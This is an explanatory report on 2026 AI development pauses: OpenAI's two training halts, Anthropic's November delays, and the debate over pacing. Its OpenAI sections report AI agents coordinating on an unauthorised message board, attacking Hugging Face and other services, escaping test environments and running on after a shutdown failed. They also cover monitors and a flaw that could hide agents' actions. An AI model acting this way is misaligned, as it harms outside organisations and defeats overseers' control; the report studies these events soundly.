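In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. To justify the pause, it argued that developers were racing to build systems that nobody, including the developers, could understand, predict or reliably control, and that unelected technology leaders should not decide alone whether to take such risks.

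More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. No leading developer paused in response, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Altman objected at the time that the letter lacked essential technical detail about what needed to pause, according to a Chinese-language report, 凤凰网科技's *上千名员工呼吁美国政府控制AI发展 OpenAI CEO奥特曼表态* (2026). *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the early calls for a moratorium were not linked to tests for dangerous capabilities. The letter set a length for the pause but did not make its start or end depend on findings about a model. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93 percent thought laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

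The letter's supporters wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the extra time Amodei asked about to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. At the same time, developers would work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

Amodei's objection is stronger against some parts of this programme than others. Six months of experiments on GPT-4 would probably have taught researchers little about swarms of agents that hack other companies, because no such agents existed. But training auditors, setting up a regulator and working out how to count chips do not require a deceptive model. In July 2026 Amodei himself signed a statement that the world still lacked the governance tools for pacing, and his own first step, outside evaluators, resembles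 the audits that the 2023 letter proposed. Starting this work earlier might have left governments better prepared, but it could also have gone ahead without stopping any training, and six months would probably not have been enough to finish it.

Amodei's argument could also justify waiting again, since later models will presumably reveal more about dangerous behaviour than current ones. He avoids this problem only if present models are already informative enough and the next ones are too dangerous to wait for. He believes both, and his main evidence is the Hugging Face attack.

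### The charge of self-interest

Some people doubted the companies' motives before the September essay. In June, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic argued for an option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Some people in the technology industry called this self-serving because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded more bluntly to the July statement: "It is their company. They could just stop."

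The signers reply that a company stopping alone would lose ground to less careful rivals without slowing the field. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagreed, arguing that stopping alone is rational when the situation is dangerous enough, and that each person or laboratory that stops makes it easier for others to follow. Companies could also negotiate with one another without waiting for the federal government. In September, state legislators called on all frontier laboratories to immediately establish a jointly negotiated pacing framework with independent verification (New York State Assembly, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work alone in 2026, so competition evidently allows limited restraint, but it is less clear whether it allows a long stop.

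*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the most developed case against letting Amodei lead the effort. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row, and was preparing to list on the stock market while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf concludes that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf also argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would make competitors adopt testing and auditing that it already does, and that Anthropic could revise the proposals whenever they got in its way.

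Karpf's deeper objection is to self-regulation. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he expects the industry to capture its monitors. He compares the scheme to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal.

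This is not entirely fair to Amodei, who asked governments to make the first step compulsory and to support the second. A company that believed in its practices would also recommend them to others, so doing so is not suspicious in itself. Karpf's point about power is harder to answer, because a company that designs the rules can leave out those that would hurt it most, even if it has good intentions. He would rather have existing regulators hold the industry liable for the harm its products cause.

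Other critics think the warnings are a form of advertising, because saying that a product could end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and writes that the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", a barrier that protects established companies from newcomers. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha disagrees and sees Amodei as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what is coming. Amodei says that Anthropic has kept warning about risks despite accusations of hype.

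The hype theory explains the executives' requests better than the staff's. The 267 employees who signed anonymously in July gained no personal publicity, though many may own shares in their companies. The moat theory deserves more attention, because large companies can more easily afford expensive safety rules. Altman acknowledged this problem in July, when he said that developers would have to find a way to pace AI that did not look like regulatory capture or collusion among the leading laboratories.

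However, a limit on progress at the frontier may not help the leading company. If it applied only to the most capable models, companies behind the frontier could use the time to catch up. It would protect the leader if it also held back those companies, for example by freezing everyone's computing power at its current level. Whether pacing would protect the leader depends on details that neither the July statement nor Amodei's three steps settle.

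### What would distinguish sincere requests from strategic ones

A company's position in the race is a poor guide to its motives for requesting a pause, because leaders and followers can both have selfish reasons. A leader may want to keep its lead, and a follower may want time to catch up. Musk signed the 2023 letter before he had a frontier model. Altman criticised that letter when OpenAI was ahead and came to favour pacing in 2026, when by Karpf's account Anthropic was beating OpenAI. But AI systems had also become far more capable and had attacked real companies in the meantime, so an honest response to events would explain his change of mind just as well.

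Postponing a valuable model or a stock market listing is a greater sacrifice for a chief executive than writing an essay or signing a statement. Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run is therefore better evidence of sincerity than Amodei's September essay, unless the company needed the time anyway. The evidence would be stronger still if Anthropic kept up its restraint after losing the lead, or after its rivals refused to join.

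The rules a company asks for can also reveal its priorities. A sincere developer should be willing to accept limits that are at least as strict for its own best models as for anyone else's, and evaluators it can't choose or dismiss. It should also show outsiders the data behind its claim that AI is speeding up AI research, since the case for pacing depends on that claim. Lobbying records would help test a company's sincerity, because they could show whether it praised pacing in public while working to weaken the rules in private.

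Karpf already accepts that Amodei means what he says, so none of this would satisfy him. He would still object until someone outside the industry had the power to enforce the rules.

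## How did OpenAI stop and restart its training in 2026?

OpenAI paused part of its training twice in 2026, both times after AI agents it was testing reached the internet without permission. The first pause began in late July and ended in stages. The second, in September, covered more work but lasted only 11 days. OpenAI itself decided when to stop and restart, and there is no sign that an outside body checked either restart.

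| | Summer pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Agents' attack on Hugging Face, then early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | A research model's unauthorised internet access |
| Start | Late July | 20 September |
| Public announcement | Remarks by Altman by 30 July, full statement on 18 August | 25 September |
| Scope | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, the largest planned run, many uses of Astra | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
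| Condition for restarting | Stricter security for each workload, more evidence of alignment for the largest run | Confirmation that the gap was closed, further red-teaming |
| Restart | In stages, with the largest run still on hold on 26 August | 1 October, announced on 23 October |

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were supposed to be taking cybersecurity tests, including one that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. According to the article, the research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI said the agents were trying to complete their tests.

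METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents later joined the attack. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents had worked together for months without OpenAI's employees knowing about the board. The agents also hacked four other services and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. According to Kahn, OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down.

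### The summer pause

OpenAI halted the riskiest uses of frontier models in its research clusters immediately after the attack, and says it restored a more limited and secure way to run code "fairly quickly". In late July it began the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and slowed work on that model too. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release.

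The company cited both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, and told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The attack probably started the pause, and Astra then gave the company a reason to extend its restrictions. Axios reported that by 30 July Altman had already said the attack forced OpenAI to pause training, while ABC News reported that the worrying assessments of Astra came in the days before the August announcement. These dates make it unlikely that the discovery about Astra prompted the two-week pause, as Deutscher (2026) suggested in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*.

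OpenAI published its full statement on 18 August, after the two weeks were over. Some coverage made the stop sound more recent or broader than it was. ABC News reported that OpenAI "would pause" some training, and the summary of *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) said that the company had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety. In its policy newsletter that week, OpenAI wrote that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

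The August statement does not name the person or committee that made the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders decide on safeguards, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. It is unclear whether the pause went through that process. The framework's rule for models under development applies at the Critical threshold, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical when it stopped work in July. No written rule therefore clearly required the company to pause in response to the attack.

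During the pause, OpenAI separated risky workloads more strictly from the internet and from one another, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced standing access. It also applied its alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning, for example by training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations.

The largest change was to monitoring. OpenAI had previously focused on the workloads it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every training run that used tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The company aimed to alert staff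 within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the alert concerned a critical security boundary and staff could not establish that it was false within another 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the activity.

This procedure made the teams on duty responsible for stopping individual runs, without waiting for executives to debate a general pause. It still depended on the monitors recognising bad behaviour. Forlini notes that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal its real aims, as Anthropic's researchers have demonstrated. Pachocki said OpenAI had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

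Work restarted unevenly, and a significant number of Astra workloads had still not restarted on 18 August. The news site Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, as saying "we are very far from everything running back to normal". The company wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before starting its largest reinforcement learning run, but it did not say how much would be enough. The Rundown AI reports that the run was still on hold on 26 August. It is unclear when the run began.

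On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the most dangerous capability rating the company had ever given. This meant that, with suitable tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. According to Fortune, OpenAI began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra within days. This was about a month after the company had slowed its development. The release was consistent with the framework, which lets OpenAI proceed with a Critical model once it judges the safeguards sufficient.

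### The September pause

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy for investigating and disclosing cases where models behave in unexpected or concerning ways. The test in which an agent contacted a public chatbot took place four days later.

The new monitoring worked better than the new procedure for stopping a run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the agent kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. That was five times the half hour that the August procedure allowed staff to rule out a false alarm.

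OpenAI disclosed the incident and the pause on 25 September. The Associated Press reported in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI decided to halt training hours after disclosing other incidents that day. OpenAI later dated the start of the pause to 20 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Carroll wrote in late September that inference "remains stopped", which fits the earlier date, so the Associated Press had probably taken the date of the announcement as the date of the decision. It is unclear who at OpenAI ordered the halt.

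The September pause was broader than the summer one. TechSpot reports that it covered training, evaluations and running the most capable models with tools, but according to Carroll, all inference for those models had stopped. KSL reports that OpenAI mentioned reinforcement learning and internal use when it announced the restart. It is less certain whether any pretraining stopped.

OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had reached the chatbot and instead planned a new run with further alignment improvements. The company therefore treated the incident as evidence of a problem with the model as well as the network, since tightening network security would not change a model's willingness to look for ways around restrictions.

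### What OpenAI meant by "confident"

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. Its incident report was more specific, requiring a confirmed repair and more red-teaming. But the company set no pass mark for the red-teaming, such as a number of failed escape attempts or a minimum period of testing. It also did not make the restart depend on anyone else's approval, so it could end the pause when its own staff were satisfied.

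The testing went well beyond the fault the research model had found. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents discovered previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by many other companies. The outline of OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists agents escaping reinforced environments, reaching the internet by new routes and communicating between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, with no internet access for frontier models in training.

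OpenAI deserves credit for running tests hard enough to find these problems, but the problems also show how much the summer's work had missed. A search that keeps finding new flaws suggests that others remain, and the most reassuring result would be a long series of failed attempts after the last repair. OpenAI seems to have understood this, because in November it did not claim that its environments were impossible to breach. "Confident" appears to have meant that an escape had become less likely and that staff could catch one sooner.

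### Whether anyone outside checked

OpenAI published its account of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed. Outsiders could not examine the new safeguards before the company relied on them.

METR had studied the July attack with OpenAI's cooperation and praised the company for sharing data broadly. But its report covered how the agents had behaved, not whether training could safely continue. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot. They found several new vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reported in October that they had not verified the repairs. Verification was important because the restart depended heavily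 on monitoring.

On 2 November, a month after training had restarted, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would join its staff in testing its defences. The company also has outside parties test its most capable models and their protections against misuse before release, but these tests happen too late to inform the decision to resume training.

Richard Ebright made a similar complaint about the H5N1 researchers in 2013, when they ended their pause without an independent assessment of the risks. The flu researchers at least needed approval from their governments and institutions to restart. OpenAI needed only its own approval, and it was losing time and money while the pause lasted. Its judgment may still have been right, but outsiders have to take its most important claim, that training was safe enough to resume, largely on trust.

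### What the pauses cost

OpenAI has described the costs but has not given a total. In August it wrote that the stronger security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size. In a late-November post proposing shared limits on AI capabilities, the company said its decision to pause had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

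The two best-documented stops lasted two weeks in summer and 11 days in September, but their 25-day sum is a poor measure of the total delay. OpenAI lost less than two weeks of progress during the summer pause because much other work continued. But its largest reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads were delayed longer, and the company had to repeat the training of the model involved in the September incident.

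OpenAI's safeguards may eventually slow its work more than the pauses did, because the safeguards are permanent. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the inference it monitors. On a fixed number of chips, the company could then do about one-sixth less of that inference. Over 12 weeks, it would lose as much work as in a complete two-week stop. This calculation is only illustrative, because the overhead varies between workloads, not all training is inference, and OpenAI can add chips.

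The clearest effect on releases is that OpenAI held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, though EconoTimes does not say for how long. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, on 5 November, five weeks after training resumed, according to its *Safety* news page. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol the same month and rated both Critical for cybersecurity.

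The commercial risk also depends on competitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reported a warning from Nick Moës, executive director of the policy organisation The Future Society, that OpenAI could be "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down alone. Anthropic did not join the summer pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's explanation that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one. Anthropic had, however, disclosed autonomous hacks by its own models. OpenAI's pauses were too short to really test Moës's prediction.

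### Incidents as a trigger

Both were incident-triggered pauses, in which a developer stops because something has already gone wrong. OpenAI restricted Astra, by contrast, because of what its tests suggested the model could do.

An incident is more persuasive than a forecast. Nobody at OpenAI had to prove that agents might attack another company, because agents had just done so. The failure also gives engineers something definite to fix, which makes it easier to agree on when the pause can end. Both probably help explain why OpenAI acted so quickly after the attack, even though stopping was expensive.

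A pause triggered by an incident begins after the harm, and this one also began long after the first signs of trouble. The agents had been cooperating for months, and OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In June, one of its agents had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. TechSpot reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities until September, and that it found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. If OpenAI had noticed that breach at the time and treated it as a reason to stop, it might have paused before July.

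The timing of this kind of pause therefore depends on how quickly the developer's monitoring detects a problem. After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its knowledge of the September incident may also be incomplete. Transluce, an independent AI research organisation, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn reported it.

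The evidence suggests that the fixes from the summer pause improved detection much more than containment or the ability to stop a run. They did not prevent another escape, but OpenAI detected the research model within minutes in September, after taking months to notice the agents' message board. On the company's account, the September incident involved one agent sending queries to a chatbot, while hundreds had joined the attack in July. Two incidents are too few to establish a trend, and agents given different tasks may behave differently.

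In September OpenAI said that it would probably have to "hit pause" again as AI develops and new problems emerge. This is realistic if each generation of models can find weaknesses that the previous one could not. But pausing in response to problems relies on each incident being mild enough to learn from, which is harder to justify as models become more capable. Pachocki told reporters in August that powerful new models could be expected to do "quite unprecedented things in the real world".

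### The requirements that followed

In November OpenAI moved towards checks that apply before anything goes wrong. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's progress into three stages, which are research, employee use and outside release. According to EconoTimes, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, for example, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. The company acknowledged that asking for stronger evidence slows releases, but said the evidence gives it more confidence to proceed.

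Some of the new measures address what went wrong in September. If a frontier research model reaches the internet, the system now alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. A tool called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. Output from frontier research models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable, so a failure of the shutdown system, which let a run continue in September, should now end the run.

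OpenAI could use such controls to stop one dangerous run in seconds without stopping its other research, which may make general pauses rarer. But its own reviewers still decide whether a model has passed. California sued the company in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments, and asked for a court order that would legally require safeguards.

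## What did Anthropic delay in late 2026, and on what terms?

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, held back the general release of new frontier models, adopted a short waiting period before new models may help build their successors, and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. Amodei announced these measures on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with proposals for legislation. Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay, whereas OpenAI had paused after its agents broke out of their tests. Anthropic set the terms of all four measures itself and can change them.

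| Measure | What continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model moves from November to January | Smaller research projects, work on existing models | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security progress |
| No general release of new frontier models | Sale of current models, internal research | Misuse filters reach Anthropic's standard |
| New frontier models do no capabilities research for 14 days | The same research with older models | 14 days pass |
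| More than 100 technical staff move to safety and security | Model building with fewer people | No end date announced |

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, while its hold on releases has no fixed length. Some news reports merged these measures. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to a model's public release.

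### Pretraining

In the essay passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the company cannot undo the theft, so it makes sense to improve that protection before training.

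January is only a target, because Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic judges that progress itself, just as OpenAI's promise to resume when it was "confident" left the decision to OpenAI. Rojas reports that Anthropic has named neither the model nor a launch date, and that its smaller-scale research continues. Amodei expects this research to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay".

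Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Recent evidence about Anthropic's speed supports this. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR had estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic would lose as much progress in a complete six-week stop as it would have lost in a twelve-week stop the year before. It is not stopping completely, so it will lose less than that.

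This is a planned delay: the developer postpones work because it does not yet consider its safeguards good enough. Such a delay is easier to organise than an emergency halt because staff can arrange other uses for the chips. But unlike OpenAI's pauses, which were triggered by incidents, it does not involve repairing a particular fault, and outsiders have to trust that the work would otherwise have started on the original date.

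Incidents probably still influenced Anthropic. In September Amodei had cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to slow down, and Anthropic's own models had hacked real systems. In February the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, so the delay looks discretionary rather than required by a written rule.

### Release and internal use

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm, such as a cyberattack. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" needed for more capable models, and that the pause had delayed some launches. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause either began after that, in the three weeks before the essay, or began earlier and delayed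 those two models.

Anthropic had done something similar before. In October, Amodei said that it had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*).

Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting employees' use of it while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. It is unclear how long the restriction lasted.

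The end of the release pause should be easier to judge than the end of the pretraining delay. Testers can measure how many harmful requests a classifier catches and how many harmless ones it blocks by mistake, though Anthropic still decides which results are good enough.

### The waiting period

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei describing this delay as an experiment and a "first small step" towards a speed limit.

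Older models can continue the same research during those two weeks. The new model can do other work, including safety research, so safety teams could study it before anyone uses it to build a successor. Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier and which research counts as aimed at capabilities. Capabilities research is hard to separate from safety research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful.

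Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The rule would cover frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, and it would limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) without banning every use of AI in AI research. He points out that companies have used models for years to write code for filtering data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. He wants to prevent "full RSI", with no human intervention or understanding, which he thinks may be possible soon.

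He compared the waiting period to "a control rod", which absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates from a model that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and that Anthropic's version would delay it by just over one month.

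Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the two or three months Amodei proposes for everyone, and no agency can extend it. Anthropic probably chose a shorter period because of competition. A company with a lead of only a few months would take a considerable risk if it alone kept each new model out of its research for that long. It could limit the damage by using its older models, but rivals could already be using their best ones. Competition doesn't explain why Anthropic chose 14 days rather than, say, 30.

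### Staff

In the months before the essay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

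These moves take people off capabilities work and add them to safety work, which a later start date does not do by itself. They are also more disruptive to reverse, since people have to hand over projects and learn new ones, but management could still move people back if competition intensified. How much the moves will slow Anthropic depends on the size of the teams that lost staff and on how much of the lost work AI agents can take over.

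### Why Amodei would slow down without stopping

Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The argument for slowing down starts from his view that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. Faster progress gives developers less time to make those choices well.

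Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic demonstrates responsible practices and competitive pressure leads others to copy them. Some of that pressure comes from recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. The November measures fit this strategy because Anthropic can point to them when it asks rivals and lawmakers to do more.

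Amodei considers two ways that legislation could pace AI development. One would limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. The other, which he prefers, would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Companies could then move faster by making their models safer, an incentive that a cap on computing power would not provide. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested letting a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted.

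The proposals partly meet Karpf's demand that the industry be liable for the harm it causes. Amodei wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas. He does not think liability is enough by itself. The proposals could cost Anthropic a lot if lawmakers adopted them.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on liability and state laws but doubts the strategy. He complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing, that careful work can make the risks very small. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks Anthropic's lead encourages others to race towards superintelligence too, and that the safety standards it offers them in return are "woefully inadequate".

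The disagreement over a full pause depends largely on how long it would take to learn to align superintelligent AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level requires many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead over China allows. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

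In September, Amodei had hoped for only an extra year or two. By his own figures, even one year would use up the US lead over Chinese models. He believes the United States can restrain China in other ways, such as export controls on chips, but his plan depends on those measures working well or China slowing down too.

### Whether the offer is too small

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, doesn't accept any of this as a reason to continue. He had compared the September essay to proposing that someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slow to 50, when the driver needs to stop. After reading the November essay, he decided that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

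Häggström calculates how much time the 14-day wait would gain humanity if recursive self-improvement takes off. Assuming that six more generations of Claude follow before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that no progress happens during each wait, the gain is 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers both assumptions generous to Anthropic. He writes that he would normally welcome three more months of life, but that Amodei could also abandon the project. In his view, anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA).

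The calculation leaves out the pretraining delay and the staff moves. Adding the six weeks once would raise the total from 12 weeks to 18, which would probably not satisfy him. It also leaves out any effect on other companies or on legislation, which is the main benefit Amodei hopes for. That benefit is speculative, but a calculation that omits it does not rebut Amodei's argument.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If there is an 80 percent chance that things go well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance when a rival does, stopping makes a good outcome less likely. This holds only if the rivals carry on regardless. If Anthropic's example might persuade them to stop too, and a general stop would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90 percent (an invented figure), Anthropic should stop if it has more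 than a two-thirds chance of persuading them.

The reasoning also depends on Anthropic being substantially safer than its rivals. Anthropic's staff have an obvious incentive to believe that, and Häggström's principle is partly a safeguard against such beliefs. But following his principle also has a drawback if a unilateral stop gives the lead to a less careful company and barely delays the danger.

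### Whether the delay fits a normal gap

Another commenter on the same post, Archimedes, asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to spend its time and computing power on post-training them anyway. In that case, it would be presenting a normal gap between training runs as a sacrifice. A third commenter found the timing suspicious because the delay would end close to the start of the new Congress.

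Anthropic's release schedule does not show when its next pretraining run was due to begin. The company launched Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, which shows only that it had been finishing models. Even if Anthropic had scheduled the next run for November, it could use the chips for post-training in the meantime, so it would lose less by waiting.

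Other commenters replied that faking a delay would not be worth the risk. Jacob Young expected an employee to blow the whistle if Anthropic used a public promise as cover for racing ahead. A commenter called Afterimage thought the company would lose trust for very little gain. Both points make an outright lie unlikely. They are weaker against the possibility that Anthropic sincerely wanted a delay but also chose a convenient moment for it, since a whistleblower would have nothing to expose.

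Training plans written before the decision and records of how Anthropic used its chips from November to January would be better evidence. Outsiders may be able to examine such records, since Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access". METR's researchers had already reviewed internal data and interviewed staff to estimate the company's speed.

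### The share price

Anthropic had listed on the stock market 11 days before the essay. Its shares rose about 7 percent when trading opened that Monday, and ABC News reports that they closed up 15.9 percent at $106.45. If investors had expected the delay to do serious damage, the price would more likely have fallen. They may have thought a six-week delay would do little harm, which would fit the suspicion that Anthropic was giving up little. They may also have thought that better security and a reputation for caution justified the delay.

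The rise is weak evidence for either reading, because too much else was happening. The shares had gained almost 11 percent on the Friday before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that they were recovering from a fall below their $83 offer price earlier that week. On the Monday, the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

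Traders also had other news about Anthropic to consider. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) linked the rise to rumours that November revenue had beaten expectations and to an analyst's optimistic forecast, without mentioning the delay. Over the weekend there had also been rumours, unconfirmed by Anthropic, that it had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Investors may have bought shares because Anthropic's models seemed more powerful than they had thought, regardless of their view of its decision to delay training the next one.

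## How much progress does each kind of pause hold back?

Delaying one training run by six weeks probably slows AI progress by only a few days, because most of the work that leads to better models carries on. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's pretraining delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. It expects a delay of weeks or months from rules against using new models for AI research, and about a year from a strict cap on research computing power. Nobody has yet tested these estimates against what happens inside a company.

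### Work that continues during a pause

A company that postpones pretraining can keep testing new methods in small experiments, and the chips it already ordered still arrive. With better methods and more computing power, the delayed run may produce a stronger model than it would have on schedule.

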